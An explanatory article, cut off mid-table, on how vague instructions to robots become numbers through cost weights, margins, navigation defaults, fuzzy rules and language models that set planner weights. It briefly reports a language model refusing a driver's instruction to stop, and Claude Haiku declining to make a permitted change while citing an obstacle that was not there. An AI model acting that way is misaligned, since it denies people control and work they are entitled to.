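# Vague Instructions to Robots: How Words Become Numbers, Who Decides What They Mean, and When Robots Ask

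## What must be decided before a robot can obey a vague instruction

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language has to turn them into numbers, such as a speed, an angle, a force or a position on a map, because its motors respond only to numbers. "Don't go anywhere dangerous" contains none. Before the robot can move, a person or program has to supply them by deciding which places count as dangerous, how close is too close, and how much longer the errand may take to avoid them. The resolution of an unclear instruction is the choice of one definite meaning that the robot can act on. The speaker is the person who gives the instruction, and a mismatch is a resolution that differs from what the speaker wanted.

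For most of the history of robotics, this hardly came up. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of single-purpose industrial robots in use at around five million, doing repetitive jobs such as spray-painting cars. An engineer works out the numbers for such a job once, and nobody talks to the machine afterwards. Humanoid robots are far fewer (about 2,500 shipped in 2024, with around 82,000 projected for 2026), but people will expect to talk to them. The article opens with an order to a care-home robot in an imagined 2036: "Run me a bath—nice and toasty."

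### Ambiguous, vague and underspecified instructions

"Toasty" is vague, meaning it has no sharp boundary. Bathwater at 20 °C is plainly not toasty, water at 39 °C probably is, and at some temperatures in between, even the resident could not say. Philosophers call these borderline cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the standard definition of a vague word as one that has them. "Near", "slowly", "careful" and "dangerous" all have borderline cases.

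An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct meanings. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen tasks for testing robot planners, uses the example "Put the cup on the kitchen table". If the kitchen holds one cup, the robot has nothing to decide, but if it holds three, the same words describe three different tasks. The robot therefore has to look at the room to find out whether the instruction is ambiguous.

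An underspecified instruction leaves out something the robot must know to act. For example, the wording of "Deliver this glass to another room" is clear, but it doesn't specify which room.

That last example comes from *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026), which criticizes roboticists for using these words inconsistently and itself classifies the glass example as ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) would not. If a man with three sisters says he will visit "one of my sisters", he hasn't said which one, but his words still have only one meaning. Other robotics papers define ambiguity by its consequences. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts an instruction as ambiguous whenever missing information or vague wording would force the robot either to make a hazardous guess or to ask a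 question. *CATWAY* (2026), a study of robot decision-making, includes among its sources of ambiguity a missing parameter "without a safe default". That qualification is sensible, since it doesn't matter which clean glass the robot uses to bring water, but both definitions classify vague and underspecified instructions as ambiguous.

The three differ in what the speaker can do about them. "The blue one" settles which cup she meant, and "the kitchen" supplies the missing room. Vagueness is harder to resolve. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker can say whether by "child" she meant a son or daughter or a young person, but she cannot make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. The resident who answers "39 degrees" when the robot asks has given it a usable number, but she may well have made it up on the spot.

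A sentence can have two of these faults. "Move closer to the table", another example from Sun and colleagues, is ambiguous if the room has several tables. It is also vague in any room, because "closer" doesn't specify how far to move.

### How a robot uses numbers

A robot moves by repeating a cycle called the control loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a program chooses an action, a controller converts the action into motor commands, and the motors move the body. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the task in this loop as a goal together with constraints on reaching it. "Bring me my pills" sets a goal, while "Don't go anywhere dangerous" changes only the constraints.

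A robot's state is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment. For a simple wheeled robot, these are its position, heading and speed. Speed is included because a rule that checks only position can miss danger. For example, a robot rolling straight toward the top of a staircase at 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it at 2 m/s², needs 0.25 m to stop. When it is 0.2 m from the edge, it is still on the floor but can't stop in time.

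A score is a number given to a state or a path to measure how good, costly or safe it is. A cost function is a score that the robot's planner, the program that picks the path, tries to make small. Usually several things matter at once, so the cost function adds up several parts and multiplies each by a weight, which fixes how much that part counts against the others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has a typical formula of this kind, written as a reward to make large instead of a cost to make small:

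R = θ₁ × (task reward) + θ₂ × (penalty for side effects)

The two thetas are the weights. Double θ₂ and the robot will put up with more delay to avoid the same damage.

The failure set contains the states that should never occur, no matter what the robot would save by entering them. For the staircase, it contains every position past the edge. A margin is the distance, or other slack, that the robot keeps between itself and the failure set or an object.

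A margin can be a soft penalty for coming close, which the robot will still accept if the shortcut saves enough, or a hard limit, which rules out coming close however much the shortcut would save. Gao and colleagues describe a third form, a budget that caps the expected penalty over a whole run. This is weaker than it sounds because the cap applies only to the average across runs. A budget of 1 per run is met if ninety-nine runs incur no penalty and the hundredth incurs 100.

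### The decisions inside "don't go anywhere dangerous"

With those terms in hand, it is possible to list what the four-word instruction leaves to be settled.

- Which things count as dangerous, and to whom? A stair edge is a danger to the robot and to anybody standing below. A toddler on the carpet is in danger from the robot.
- Which quantity matters? It could be distance, speed or force. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that work beside people, covers one method that keeps the robot at a protective distance and another that permits contact but limits its force and pressure. A robot can be safe by the second method while touching someone.
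- How large is the margin?
- Is the limit hard or soft?
- How does it trade against the task? For a soft limit this is the weight. For a hard one, it is what the robot does when no permitted route remains: stop, turn back, or put a question to the speaker.
- How long does it apply? The speaker may have meant this errand only, or every errand until further notice. If somebody fits a stair gate next week, the robot needs to know whether the order still covers the stairs.

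### Two routes past a staircase

A small example shows how much hangs on these answers. A robot has to cross a landing and has two routes. One is 6 m long and passes 0.3 m from the edge of the stairs. The other is 9 m long and passes 1.5 m from it. Take a soft margin of 1 m and score each route like this:

score = length + w × (shortfall)²

The shortfall is how far inside the 1 m margin the route comes, and w is the weight. The long route never comes within a metre, so its shortfall is zero and its score is 9 whatever the weight. The short route has a shortfall of 0.7 m, which squares to 0.49. It scores 6 + 2.45 = 8.45 with w = 5, so the robot takes it, but 6 + 4.9 = 10.9 with w = 10, so the robot takes the long route instead. The two routes tie when 0.49w equals the 3 m difference in length, near w = 6.1.

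Now replace the soft cost with a hard margin, and let the robot take the shortest route that the margin permits.

| Rule | 6 m route (0.3 m from edge) | 9 m route (1.5 m from edge) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, w = 5 | 8.45 | 9 | Takes the short route |
| Soft, w = 10 | 10.9 | 9 | Takes the long route |
| Hard, 0.25 m | Allowed | Allowed | Takes the short route |
| Hard, 0.5 m | Forbidden | Allowed | Takes the long route |
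| Hard, 2 m | Forbidden | Forbidden | Stops |

A hard 2 m margin looks like the most careful choice, but it leaves the robot standing on the landing. If the 2 m margin is soft instead, with w = 10, the robot takes the long route because it has the lower score, 11.5 against 34.9 for the short one.

Squaring the shortfall in the formula is also a decision. If the shortfall is not squared, with the original 1 m margin and w = 5, the short route has a cost of 6 + 3.5 = 9.5 and the robot takes the long route. If the shortfall is squared, but w is 10 and the margin is cut from 1 m to 0.8 m, the short route has a cost of 8.5 and the robot takes it. A speaker watching from the doorway would have a view on whether the robot should have gone so near the stairs, but not on which exponent the formula should use.

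### Who chooses

The speaker can make some of these choices by saying, for example, "stay a metre from the stairs", but people rarely talk like that. Somebody else has to decide whatever the speaker leaves open.

Often that is an engineer who never meets her and who makes the choice by setting a default. Nav2, an open-source navigation program for mobile robots, places a lethal cost around each obstacle, out to the robot's own radius, and beyond that a soft cost that fades with distance. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* gives a default radius of 0.55 m for this zone and a default decay factor of 10, while the sample configuration in Nav2's *Costmap 2D* sets the factor to 1. At 20 cm beyond the lethal zone, a factor of 10 leaves about 14 per cent of the starting cost and a factor of 1 leaves about 82 per cent. Nav2's *Asymmetric Inflation Layer Parameters* gives a default radius of 2.0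 m for a variant of the same layer that encourages robots to keep left or right. For the older ROS software, ROS Wiki's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* leaves the decay function to "the user", meaning the person configuring the robot, who may no longer be there when someone gives it an order.

An AI model can also choose. In Talk2Drive, an open-source system for voice-controlled cars, a speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words and a language model converts them into a command that the car executes. In other designs, a model marks out a forbidden region, and a program called a safety filter checks each planned movement to keep the robot out.

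Training data can determine what a vague phrase means without anyone choosing a number. If a robot learns to move by copying human demonstrations, and the demonstrators usually passed half a metre from the table, "near the table" will come to mean roughly half a metre. Finally, standards bodies set limits for whole classes of machine, usually without knowing what any particular speaker will say.

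Several people and systems may help determine what one instruction means. For example, the speaker says "careful", a language model translates that into "high caution", and an engineer decided months ago that high caution means w = 10. If the robot then takes the wrong route, it can be hard to tell which of the three caused the error.

### Why mismatch is hard to measure

Measuring a mismatch requires knowing what the robot did and what the speaker wanted. The robot's log records what it did. When an instruction is ambiguous, we can usually find out what the speaker wanted too, because the speaker meant one particular cup and can point to it.

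A vague instruction may not correspond to any exact number. In a 1902 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce defined vagueness as uncertainty that arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate". On that view, a listener could know everything about the speaker and still not find the number, because she never had one. Asking other people does not produce one either. In a 1978 experiment cited in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people disagreed with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and were also inconsistent in their own answers.

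So researchers use stand-ins, mainly ratings, labels, corrections and takeovers. All of them pick up something besides mismatch.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models that read images and text could tell safe from unsafe moments in 34,912 frames of robot recordings. The correct labels came from distance thresholds, which differed between the three sources of data. "Unsafe" meant closer than 0.6 m to a pedestrian in the first, closer than 0.35 m to an obstacle in the second, and closer than 0.5 m to either in the third. A robot 0.4 m from a wall was therefore "unsafe" in the third dataset but only "potentially unsafe" in the second.

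The prompt reasonably left out the thresholds, which would have given away the labelling rule, and used words instead, including "extreme proximity to a person or obstacle". No configuration caught more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames. These were small open models, and much of that failure is surely poor judgement of distance and motion. But some of it could be a disagreement about whether 0.55 m from a pedestrian is *extreme* proximity, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

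Human labels have a different weakness. *SafeStage* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, compared its automatic verdicts with those of human reviewers on 240 rendered videos. The automatic evaluators caught 98.77 per cent of the violations that the reviewers marked. *SafeStage* still does not treat the human labels as the truth, because brief contacts and small violations of clearance are hard to see on video. The reviewers were also given the safety requirement for each task. The high agreement therefore shows that people and software can apply a stated rule alike, but not that the rule is what a speaker means by "safe".

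Corrections, such as pushing the robot's arm aside or picking the better of two paths, at least come from someone affected by the outcome. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) points out that methods for learning from such feedback typically assume the person's input is optimal, or optimal apart from random noise, and that real human input routinely is neither. A person who pushes the arm 10 cm may want it moved 10 cm, or may have stopped there because they couldn't comfortably reach any further.

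Some studies get an exact target by setting it themselves. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) ran tests with simulated users, each with a reward function the researchers had written, so the right answer was known from the start. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) used real people but first taught them a scoring rule, in dollars, for a delivery vehicle on a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. Both methods are good for checking a learning algorithm, but they remove the vagueness, so they cannot show how well a robot copes with it.

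Takeovers seem the most natural measure for cars, because a driver who grabs the controls presumably dislikes what the car is doing. *LLM4AD* (2024) used the takeover rate as its main measure of how well Talk2Drive, then running on GPT-4, suited individual drivers. It reported that takeovers fell by between 56.3 and 100 per cent, depending on the driving scenario.

Drivers take over from an automated function for different reasons, which a raw count of takeovers would mix together. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, lent Porsches to commuters for a week and had them explain aloud every intervention in an automatic speed-control function. (The function took no spoken instructions, so the study is evidence about takeovers, not language.) The final data covered 17 drivers and 3,335 interventions. With each driver weighted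 equally, personal preference accounted for 53.7 per cent of interventions. Another 27.7 per cent were responses to traffic that the function was not designed to handle, and 12.3 per cent corrected bad map or sensor data.

Drivers who intervened more often per minute were less satisfied, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But the number of interventions does not show whether to raise or lower a setting. Among the preference-based speed changes at curves, turns and roundabouts, 21.2 per cent were by drivers who wanted to take a turn more slowly and 21.0 per cent by drivers who wanted to take one faster. Changing the default speed for turns in either direction would have pleased one group and displeased the other.

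Spoken commands give drivers further reasons to take control. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) reran Talk2Drive on 30 spoken commands with four language models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some models took many seconds to respond, and one refused an instruction to stop. A driver who brakes because the car is late or has refused adds to the takeover count, just as if the model had misjudged "slow down a bit". The count also leaves out drivers who find the car slightly too brisk but put up with it.

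## How people and a language model turn "slightly" and "near" into numbers

Many instructions ask a robot to change something that already has a numerical value, as in "come slightly closer," "go a bit faster" or "grip it somewhat harder." The size of the change depends on one adverb. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured the numbers a language model supplies for ten of these adverbs.

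### Ten adverbs and one setting

The test involved office planning rather than robotics. A job was divided into three tasks, whose shares of working time had to add up to 100 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, received the sentence "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation" and had to enter the new shares through a software tool. Tabach ranked the words from weakest to strongest: "slightly" and "marginally"; "somewhat" and "mildly"; "moderately"; "considerably" and "substantially"; "significantly"; "drastically" and "dramatically". Tabach ran each prompt 30 times at each of two temperatures (the temperature sets how much randomness goes into a model's output). A second set of prompts, described below, brought the total to 6,620 runs. The figures that follow are for temperature zero unless otherwise stated.

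The ten words produced five different medians. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50 per cent in every run. "Moderately" gave 45 per cent, less than "slightly". The stronger words gave 60, 65 or 70 per cent, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70. When the prompt named an exact percentage, Haiku entered exactly that percentage, so it lost the distinctions between the adverbs when it interpreted them, not when it used the tool.

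It is hard to say how bad this is, because the sentence gave Haiku no starting figure to add "slightly more" to. Fifty per cent may be a hedge, as Tabach suggests, or it may be what Haiku enters for any request for more. The experiment didn't include a run with no adverb, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

The second set of prompts did state the current share, which Tabach varied over ten values from 0 to 89 per cent. The starting share now explained 78.2 per cent of the variation in the output, and the word only 7.9 per cent. Some of that gap would appear even if each word always meant the same change. A program that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would turn starts of 0 and 50 into 5, 20, 55 and 70, and the start would account for 92 per cent of the variance in those four numbers. At low starting shares, however, the word explained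 more than the start did. For starting shares up to 25 per cent, the word explained 65.3 per cent of the variation and the start 12.5 per cent. Between 32 and 75 per cent, the start explained 88.0 per cent and the word 6.5 per cent.

The sizes of the changes are better evidence that the choice of word mattered less as the starting share rose. When the share started at 0 or 5 per cent, the stronger words raised it about 40 points more than the weaker ones did. At 50 per cent, the gap was 5 points. At 75 per cent, all ten words gave a median of 80, so "drastically increase" and "slightly increase" both meant a rise of 5 points.

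With the share at 89 per cent, Haiku changed nothing in 121 of 300 runs. It wrote a reply instead, usually citing the rule that the shares must add up to 100, even though 11 points were still free. The five weakest words always led to a small increase, while "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to an increase. "Dramatically" led to one in a single run out of 30, but "drastically" did so in 28, with a median of 91.2 per cent. A speaker could not have guessed this difference. For a robot close to a limit, doing nothing and explaining why may well be the right response, but it should not depend on which near-synonym the speaker picks.

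Raising the temperature to 0.7 gave six medians instead of five and 103 inactive runs instead of 121, so the pattern doesn't depend on a temperature of zero. The test covered only one small model, one invented office task and requests for increases. Tabach hasn't yet compared the model with people. A researcher ranked the ten words, and if people also fail to separate "slightly" from "mildly", Haiku's doing so may cause them few problems.

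### What people mean by "slightly"

Psychologists have tried to put numbers on adverbs since at least the 1950s. In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, Cliff (1955) proposed that some adverbs multiply the value of the word they modify, and found support for this in another researcher's data. Cliff (1959) developed the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers*. If it is right, each of these adverbs has one number, so a robot could store 0.4 for "slightly", for example, and apply it to any word.

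More recent data allow a rough check. In *Quantifying the qualities of language*, Hancock and Volante (2020), who were interested partly in the wording of instructions to robots, asked students to place phrases such as "slightly agree" on a slider from −100 to +100. They analysed 94 sets of answers. Plain "agree" averaged 64.4 and plain "disagree" −50.6. Dividing the average for each modified phrase by the average for the plain one gives the modifier's multiplier.

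| Adverb | Mean with "agree" (standard deviation) | Multiplier | Mean with "disagree" (standard deviation) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slightly | 26.4 (26.5) | 0.41 | −14.0 (33.1) | 0.28 |
| mildly | 32.0 (27.3) | 0.50 | −22.9 (32.7) | 0.45 |
| somewhat | 38.5 (21.4) | 0.60 | −18.5 (36.4) | 0.37 |
| moderately | 47.0 (30.9) | 0.73 | −36.9 (38.2) | 0.73 |
| strongly | 90.0 (19.6) | 1.40 | −71.3 (56.8) | 1.41 |

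"Moderately" and "strongly" fit Cliff's idea almost exactly, but "somewhat" does not, and its order relative to "mildly" reverses between the two halves of the table. These multipliers are for agreement and may not hold for speed or distance.

The standard deviations matter more for a robot than the averages do. If an engineer sets the default for "slightly" at the average, 26.4, the root-mean-square error from what people meant will be 26.5 points, about as large as the default itself. No other single default can do better by this measure. Using the average for "mildly", 32.0, raises the error only to 27.1, so treating the two words as the same, as Haiku did, adds very little error across a population.

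The difference between "mildly" and "slightly" can still matter to an individual speaker. If she says "mildly", sees the robot move too far and corrects herself to "slightly", she expects a smaller movement, but a system that treats the two words as the same will repeat the first one. Haiku also placed "moderately" below "slightly", while the students placed it about 20 points above, and nothing in the student data resembles that reversal.

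The spread in the table is probably too wide. If every student had put "strongly disagree" somewhere between −100 and 0, a mean of −71.3 would allow a standard deviation of at most about 45. The actual standard deviation was 56.8, so some students must have put the phrase on the "agree" side, presumably by mistake. Hancock and Volante removed people who failed attention checks, but some mistakes evidently remained.

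Researchers have studied words for probability for longer. Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, collected averages from 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that most varied only modestly between groups such as students, doctors and science writers. "Possible" was an exception, with distinctly different meanings for different people. They also found a simple rule for "very", which moves a phrase half of the remaining way to 0 or 100 per cent. If "likely" means 67 per cent, "very likely" should mean about 83 per cent.

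In a second, larger survey by Hancock and Volante, of 326 students, "likely" averaged 66.7 per cent and "very likely" only 72.4. The same students gave "impossible" an average of 10.6 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent Mosteller and Youtz report, so their answers were generally closer to the middle of the scale. That may explain part of the difference.

People can disagree widely about what a word means even when their average answer is stable. In a declassified CIA study that Hancock and Volante describe, military pilots gave figures for "probably" that ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. A default based on the average would be wrong for many of them.

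Listeners may infer some of what an adverb conveys from its length and rarity, rather than from a meaning stored with the word. Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, asked 30 people for the dollar price of a laptop, a watch or a coffee maker described with one of 40 adverbs, as in "phenomenally expensive". People gave higher prices for longer and rarer adverbs, and each extra syllable added about 9 per cent. Bennett and Goodman suggest that when a word takes more effort to produce, listeners infer that the speaker had a reason for the effort. But length and rarity together accounted for only 1.5 per cent of the variance in (log) price. Differences between the people answering and between the three products accounted for most of the rest.

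### What counts as "near"

"Near" has no fixed scale. *NEAR and FAR in English and Finnish* points out that Mercury is near the Sun at about 30 million miles and a plant is near a window at 2 cm. Even when the objects stay the same, people treat nearness as a matter of degree. In a 1996 experiment by Logan and Sadler, people saw an X on an invisible seven-by-seven grid with an O at its centre, and rated "the X is near to the O" from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). Costello and Kelleher (2006), in *Spatial Prepositions in Context*, reproduce the average ratings, which fell with distance but showed no cutoff where "near" stopped applying. The averages were 8.52, 5.91 and 4.47 when the X was one, two and three cells to the left of the O, and still around 2 when it was in the corners.

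Distance alone doesn't determine the rating. Costello and Kelleher repeated the task with a third shape in some pictures, and their 12 participants gave lower ratings for "near" when it was there, even when it sat on the far side of the central object. Distance to the central object correlated with the ratings at about 0.93. Adding the distance to the third shape raised the correlation to about 0.99:

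nearness ≈ (distance from the object to the third shape) − (distance from the object to the landmark)

Burigo and Coventry, in *Context Affects Scale Selection for Proximity Terms*, likewise found across three experiments that a third object changes how well "near" and "far" describe the distance between two others. Hund and Plumert (2007), in *What Counts as By?*, found that adults were less willing to call a block "by" a landmark at an intermediate distance if other blocks lay in between. So if someone tells a robot to put a mug near the sink, 40 cm may count as near on an empty counter but not on a crowded one, and a fixed default in centimetres may not work for both.

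The most useful study of how people differ over "near" is Hall and Jones's *Cultural and Language Influences on the Interpretation of Spatial Prepositions*. They gave 108 people in Britain, Austria and the United States a map and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how well each of 16 Welsh villages fitted a caption with the word "near". Almost everyone gave a 9 to Aberthin, which is close to the place in the caption. People agreed much less about villages at middling distances. Colwinston had a median rating of 5 in Britain, where the middle half of the ratings covered three points of the scale, and 2 in the United States, where the middle half covered four. Hall and Jones tried formulas based on straight-line distance, road distance and concentric bands, but none fitted the ratings well. They attribute the differences between countries mostly to local knowledge rather than culture.

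This pattern is awkward for robots because people disagree about places that are neither obviously near nor obviously far, where what the robot does depends on its default. They agree about the obvious cases, but any sensible default would be right there anyway.

The meaning of "this" and "that" also depends on distance, and on whose position the distance is measured from. In *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026) gave 320 native speakers of English or Chinese questions about two people at opposite ends of a table with three plates of fruit on it. One of them says "Eat that plate", and the respondent has to work out which plates are left. When the other person was speaking, about two thirds of the English speakers judged "this" and "that" from the other person's position and a third from their own. Chinese speakers switched positions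 easily, but split about evenly over which end of the table "that" referred to.

Wang and colleagues then tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models did not reliably distinguish near from far, and they followed an English pattern even in Chinese. These models are much stronger than Haiku, but they were given the questions as text, whereas a robot with a camera would see where each person is standing.

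### How close a robot may come

A robot also needs a distance to keep from people when nobody gives an instruction, such as when it passes someone in a corridor. Safety standards provide a way to calculate the gap that prevents injury. To measure the separate gap at which people feel comfortable, researchers ask them.

Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, drove past them at 0.35 m/s. The passing distance ranged from 50 to 130 cm, measured between the centres of the person and the robot. After each pass the participants rated their comfort from 1 to 7. The average rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm and then levelled off. The researchers fitted this curve:

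comfort = 1 + 5.71 × (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here d is the distance in centimetres and σ sets how quickly comfort rises.

The curve has no step, so the researchers have to pick a cut-off. They pick a rating of 6, which gives 80 cm, or about 36 cm of clear space between the bodies, and they call the choice arbitrary. If σ is about 39 cm, the value that reproduces their 80 cm, a cut-off of 5 would give 61 cm and 6.5 would give a metre.

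The answer also depends on the robot's preceding passes. The robot passed each participant at increasing distances and then at decreasing ones, and σ was about 34 cm for the first series and 44 cm for the second. A rating of 6 therefore corresponds to about 69 cm if the robot has been giving more room each time and about 90 cm if it has been giving less.

People's ratings varied much more at short range, with a standard deviation of 1.75 at 50 cm and 0.64 at 110 cm. Passing distance is therefore an easier case than "slightly", because a large default distance suits nearly everyone. But it can require a lot of floor space. The test corridor was 2.2 m wide, and many corridors in homes are narrower.

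The evidence is less consistent for a robot that drives straight up to someone, as it must to hand over a glass. Neggers and colleagues note that in some earlier studies, people wanted the robot to stop further away than another person would, while in others they accepted it within 45 cm, a distance usually reserved for embracing or whispering.

Experience probably accounts for some of this. In *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work*, Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues (2022) had a mobile factory robot approach 72 people, and the distance they wanted it to keep shrank as they got used to it. A default based on first encounters will therefore be too wide for someone who has lived with the robot for a month. Direction also matters. According to *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human when Passed by a Robot*, people are less comfortable when a robot passes behind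 them than in front, so the space it leaves around a person shouldn't be a circle.

### Fuzzy control: drawing the word as a curve

Engineers could program with words like "near" and "slow" long before language models. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer at Berkeley, proposed fuzzy sets, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. A person 80 cm from a robot might be "near" to degree 0.7. This number measures how well the word fits, not the chance that the person is near, since the robot may know the distance to the millimetre. In the mid-1970s Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian, in London, used fuzzy sets to control a small steam engine. They wrote rules in words about its pressure and speed, and a program turned the rules into settings for the heat and the throttle.

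A fuzzy controller for a robot that slows down around people could have two rules.

- If the person is near, go slow.
- If the person is far, go briskly.

The engineer draws a curve for each word. For example, "near" could be 1 up to 0.5 m and fall in a straight line to 0 at 1.5 m, and "far" could be 1 minus "near". "Slow" could be a triangle that starts at 0 m/s, peaks at 0.3 and ends at 0.6, and "briskly" could be one that starts at 0.6, peaks at 0.9 and ends at 1.2.

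Now put a person 0.8 m away. "Near" is (1.5 − 0.8) / 1.0 = 0.7 and "far" is 0.3. Mamdani's method cuts the top off each speed triangle at the height of its rule, so "slow" keeps everything below 0.7 and "briskly" everything below 0.3. The areas that remain are 0.273 and 0.153. The robot's speed is the balance point of the two shapes together:

speed = (0.273 × 0.3 + 0.153 × 0.9) / (0.273 + 0.153) = 0.52 m/s

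The same rules give 0.3 m/s at 0.5 m, 0.6 m/s at 1 m and 0.9 m/s at 1.5 m, and the speed changes smoothly in between. Unlike Haiku's settings, the speed is always the same at a given distance and can be traced to a curve, which anyone who objects to the result can look up.

An engineer still chooses the curves. If "near" ends at 1.2 m instead of 1.5 m, the speed at 0.8 m rises from 0.52 to 0.57 m/s. If the program shrinks each triangle to the height of its rule instead of cutting off the top, the speed falls to 0.48 m/s.

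Adverbs are a further difficulty. Zadeh usually treated "very" by squaring the degree, so a person who is "near" to a degree of 0.7 is "very near" to a degree of 0.49. But squaring 1 gives 1, so anyone who is fully "near" is also fully "very near". *Predicate and Set Bundles in Multi-valued Logic* (2026) uses a different operation that avoids this. In its example, a man of six feet is fully "tall" but only 70 per cent "very tall". The 70 per cent figure seems plausible, but it is an illustration rather than a measurement.

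An engineer could take the curves from surveys instead, but an average curve hides disagreement between people. A value of 0.5 for "near" at one metre could mean that everyone finds the word half right, or that half of them find it exactly right and the other half plainly wrong. In the second case, a robot that slows down halfway suits nobody. Answers about the Welsh villages at middling distances fell somewhere between these two cases.

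A fuzzy controller also works only with words for which someone has already drawn a curve. If the speaker says "gingerly" and it has no curve, an engineer has to decide whether the word is about speed, force, distance or all three before drawing one. A language model will return a number for "gingerly" immediately, which is much of the reason for putting a model between the speaker and the planner.

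## "Drive carefully": a language model sets the weights of a motion planner

In *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024), a person tells a wheeled robot to "drive carefully". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, turns the words into weights and a target speed for a conventional planner, which drives the robot. Systems from 2026 still work the same way.

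### Model predictive control

The planner uses model predictive control. A mathematical model of the robot's motion predicts where a series of accelerations and turns will take the robot over the next short stretch, and the planner looks for the series with the lowest cost. The robot carries out only the first step, then the planner starts again from the robot's new position. If a pedestrian changes direction, the next plan allows for it a fraction of a second later.

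For following a path, the cost function in *Hey Robot!* has five terms:

cost = w₁ × (error to the side of the path) + w₂ × (error along the path) + w₃ × (speed − reference speed)² + w₄ × (acceleration)² + w₅ × (turning rate)²

A separate hard limit rules out any plan in which the robot would overlap a pedestrian. The language model can change the cost function but not this limit.

In a simplified case, the robot is 1 m/s below its reference speed, and the planner looks one second ahead and considers only speed and acceleration. The planner then chooses an acceleration of w₃ / (w₃ + w₄), in m/s². This is 0.5 m/s² when both weights are 1, and 0.29 m/s² when w₃ is 0.5 and w₄ is 1.25. With the second pair of weights, the robot speeds up more gently, but on an empty path it still ends up at the reference speed. Making it cruise more slowly requires a lower reference speed.

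### From a sentence to five weights

In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), Yu, Gileadi and colleagues had already connected GPT-4 to a planner of this kind. GPT-4 first used a template to describe the desired motion in words, then wrote code that set the weights and targets for a list of ready-made terms. The system managed 90 per cent of 17 tasks for a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50 per cent for a system that combined ready-made movements. Most of the tasks had a result that a program could check, such as a fully open drawer. "Spin fast" did not. Its expected result was a fast turning speed, which is as vague as the instruction. Yu and colleagues gave "walk gracefully" as an example of something hard to specify in language.

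*Hey Robot!* splits the job into steps, with a separate prompt for each of the first three.

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the instruction and the code of the present cost function, and decides whether that function is sufficient. It is for "be faster", but not for "follow the closest human".
2. If the function is not sufficient, the model writes a new one. To follow a person, for example, it adds the squared distance to the nearest one.
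3. The model rates the importance of each term from 0 to 10, and sets physical values such as the reference speed directly.
4. A program divides each rating by the mean rating, and the results are the weights.

Martinez-Baselga and colleagues ask the language model for ratings because language models are unreliable at choosing raw weights. In their experience, the model does choose reasonable values for speed, which has a physical meaning in metres per second. Generating new weights takes about 3 seconds, and generating a new cost function takes about 7.

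Suppose the model rates the five terms 8, 8, 4, 10 and 10. Dividing each rating by their mean, 8, gives weights of 1, 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25. Ratings of 4, 4, 2, 5 and 5 would give the same weights. The division does no harm, because doubling every weight would double the cost of every plan, and the same plan would still have the lowest cost. But a rating of 7 could be relatively high or low, depending on the other ratings.

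This explains the only failures when the researchers tested the rating step ten times on each of six instructions. In two of the ten attempts at "Be smoother", the model raised the ratings for acceleration and turning but raised the path ratings by more. For example, if every rating starts at 5 and the smoothness ratings rise to 7 while the path ratings rise to 10, the smoothness weights fall from 1 to 0.90.

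A robot with those weights might not move less smoothly. Smoothness now counts for less relative to staying on the path, but for more relative to keeping up speed, whose weight has fallen to 0.64. The test could not show whether the robot would move less smoothly, because the researchers scored the results by whether the weights and other values had changed in the direction they expected.

### Ten runs down a corridor

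They did measure movement in a simulated corridor with pedestrians. In all six conditions the robot was told to follow a path down the middle, and in five of them it was given another instruction too. The table gives averages over ten runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Further instruction | Mean speed (m/s) | Smallest distance to a pedestrian (m) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 (0.12) | 0.22 (0.04) | 14.1 (0.8) |
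| Drive quickly | 2.56 (0.17) | 0.19 (0.06) | 13.7 (1.1) |
| Drive carefully | 1.38 (0.04) | 0.15 (0.04) | 24.1 (0.7) |
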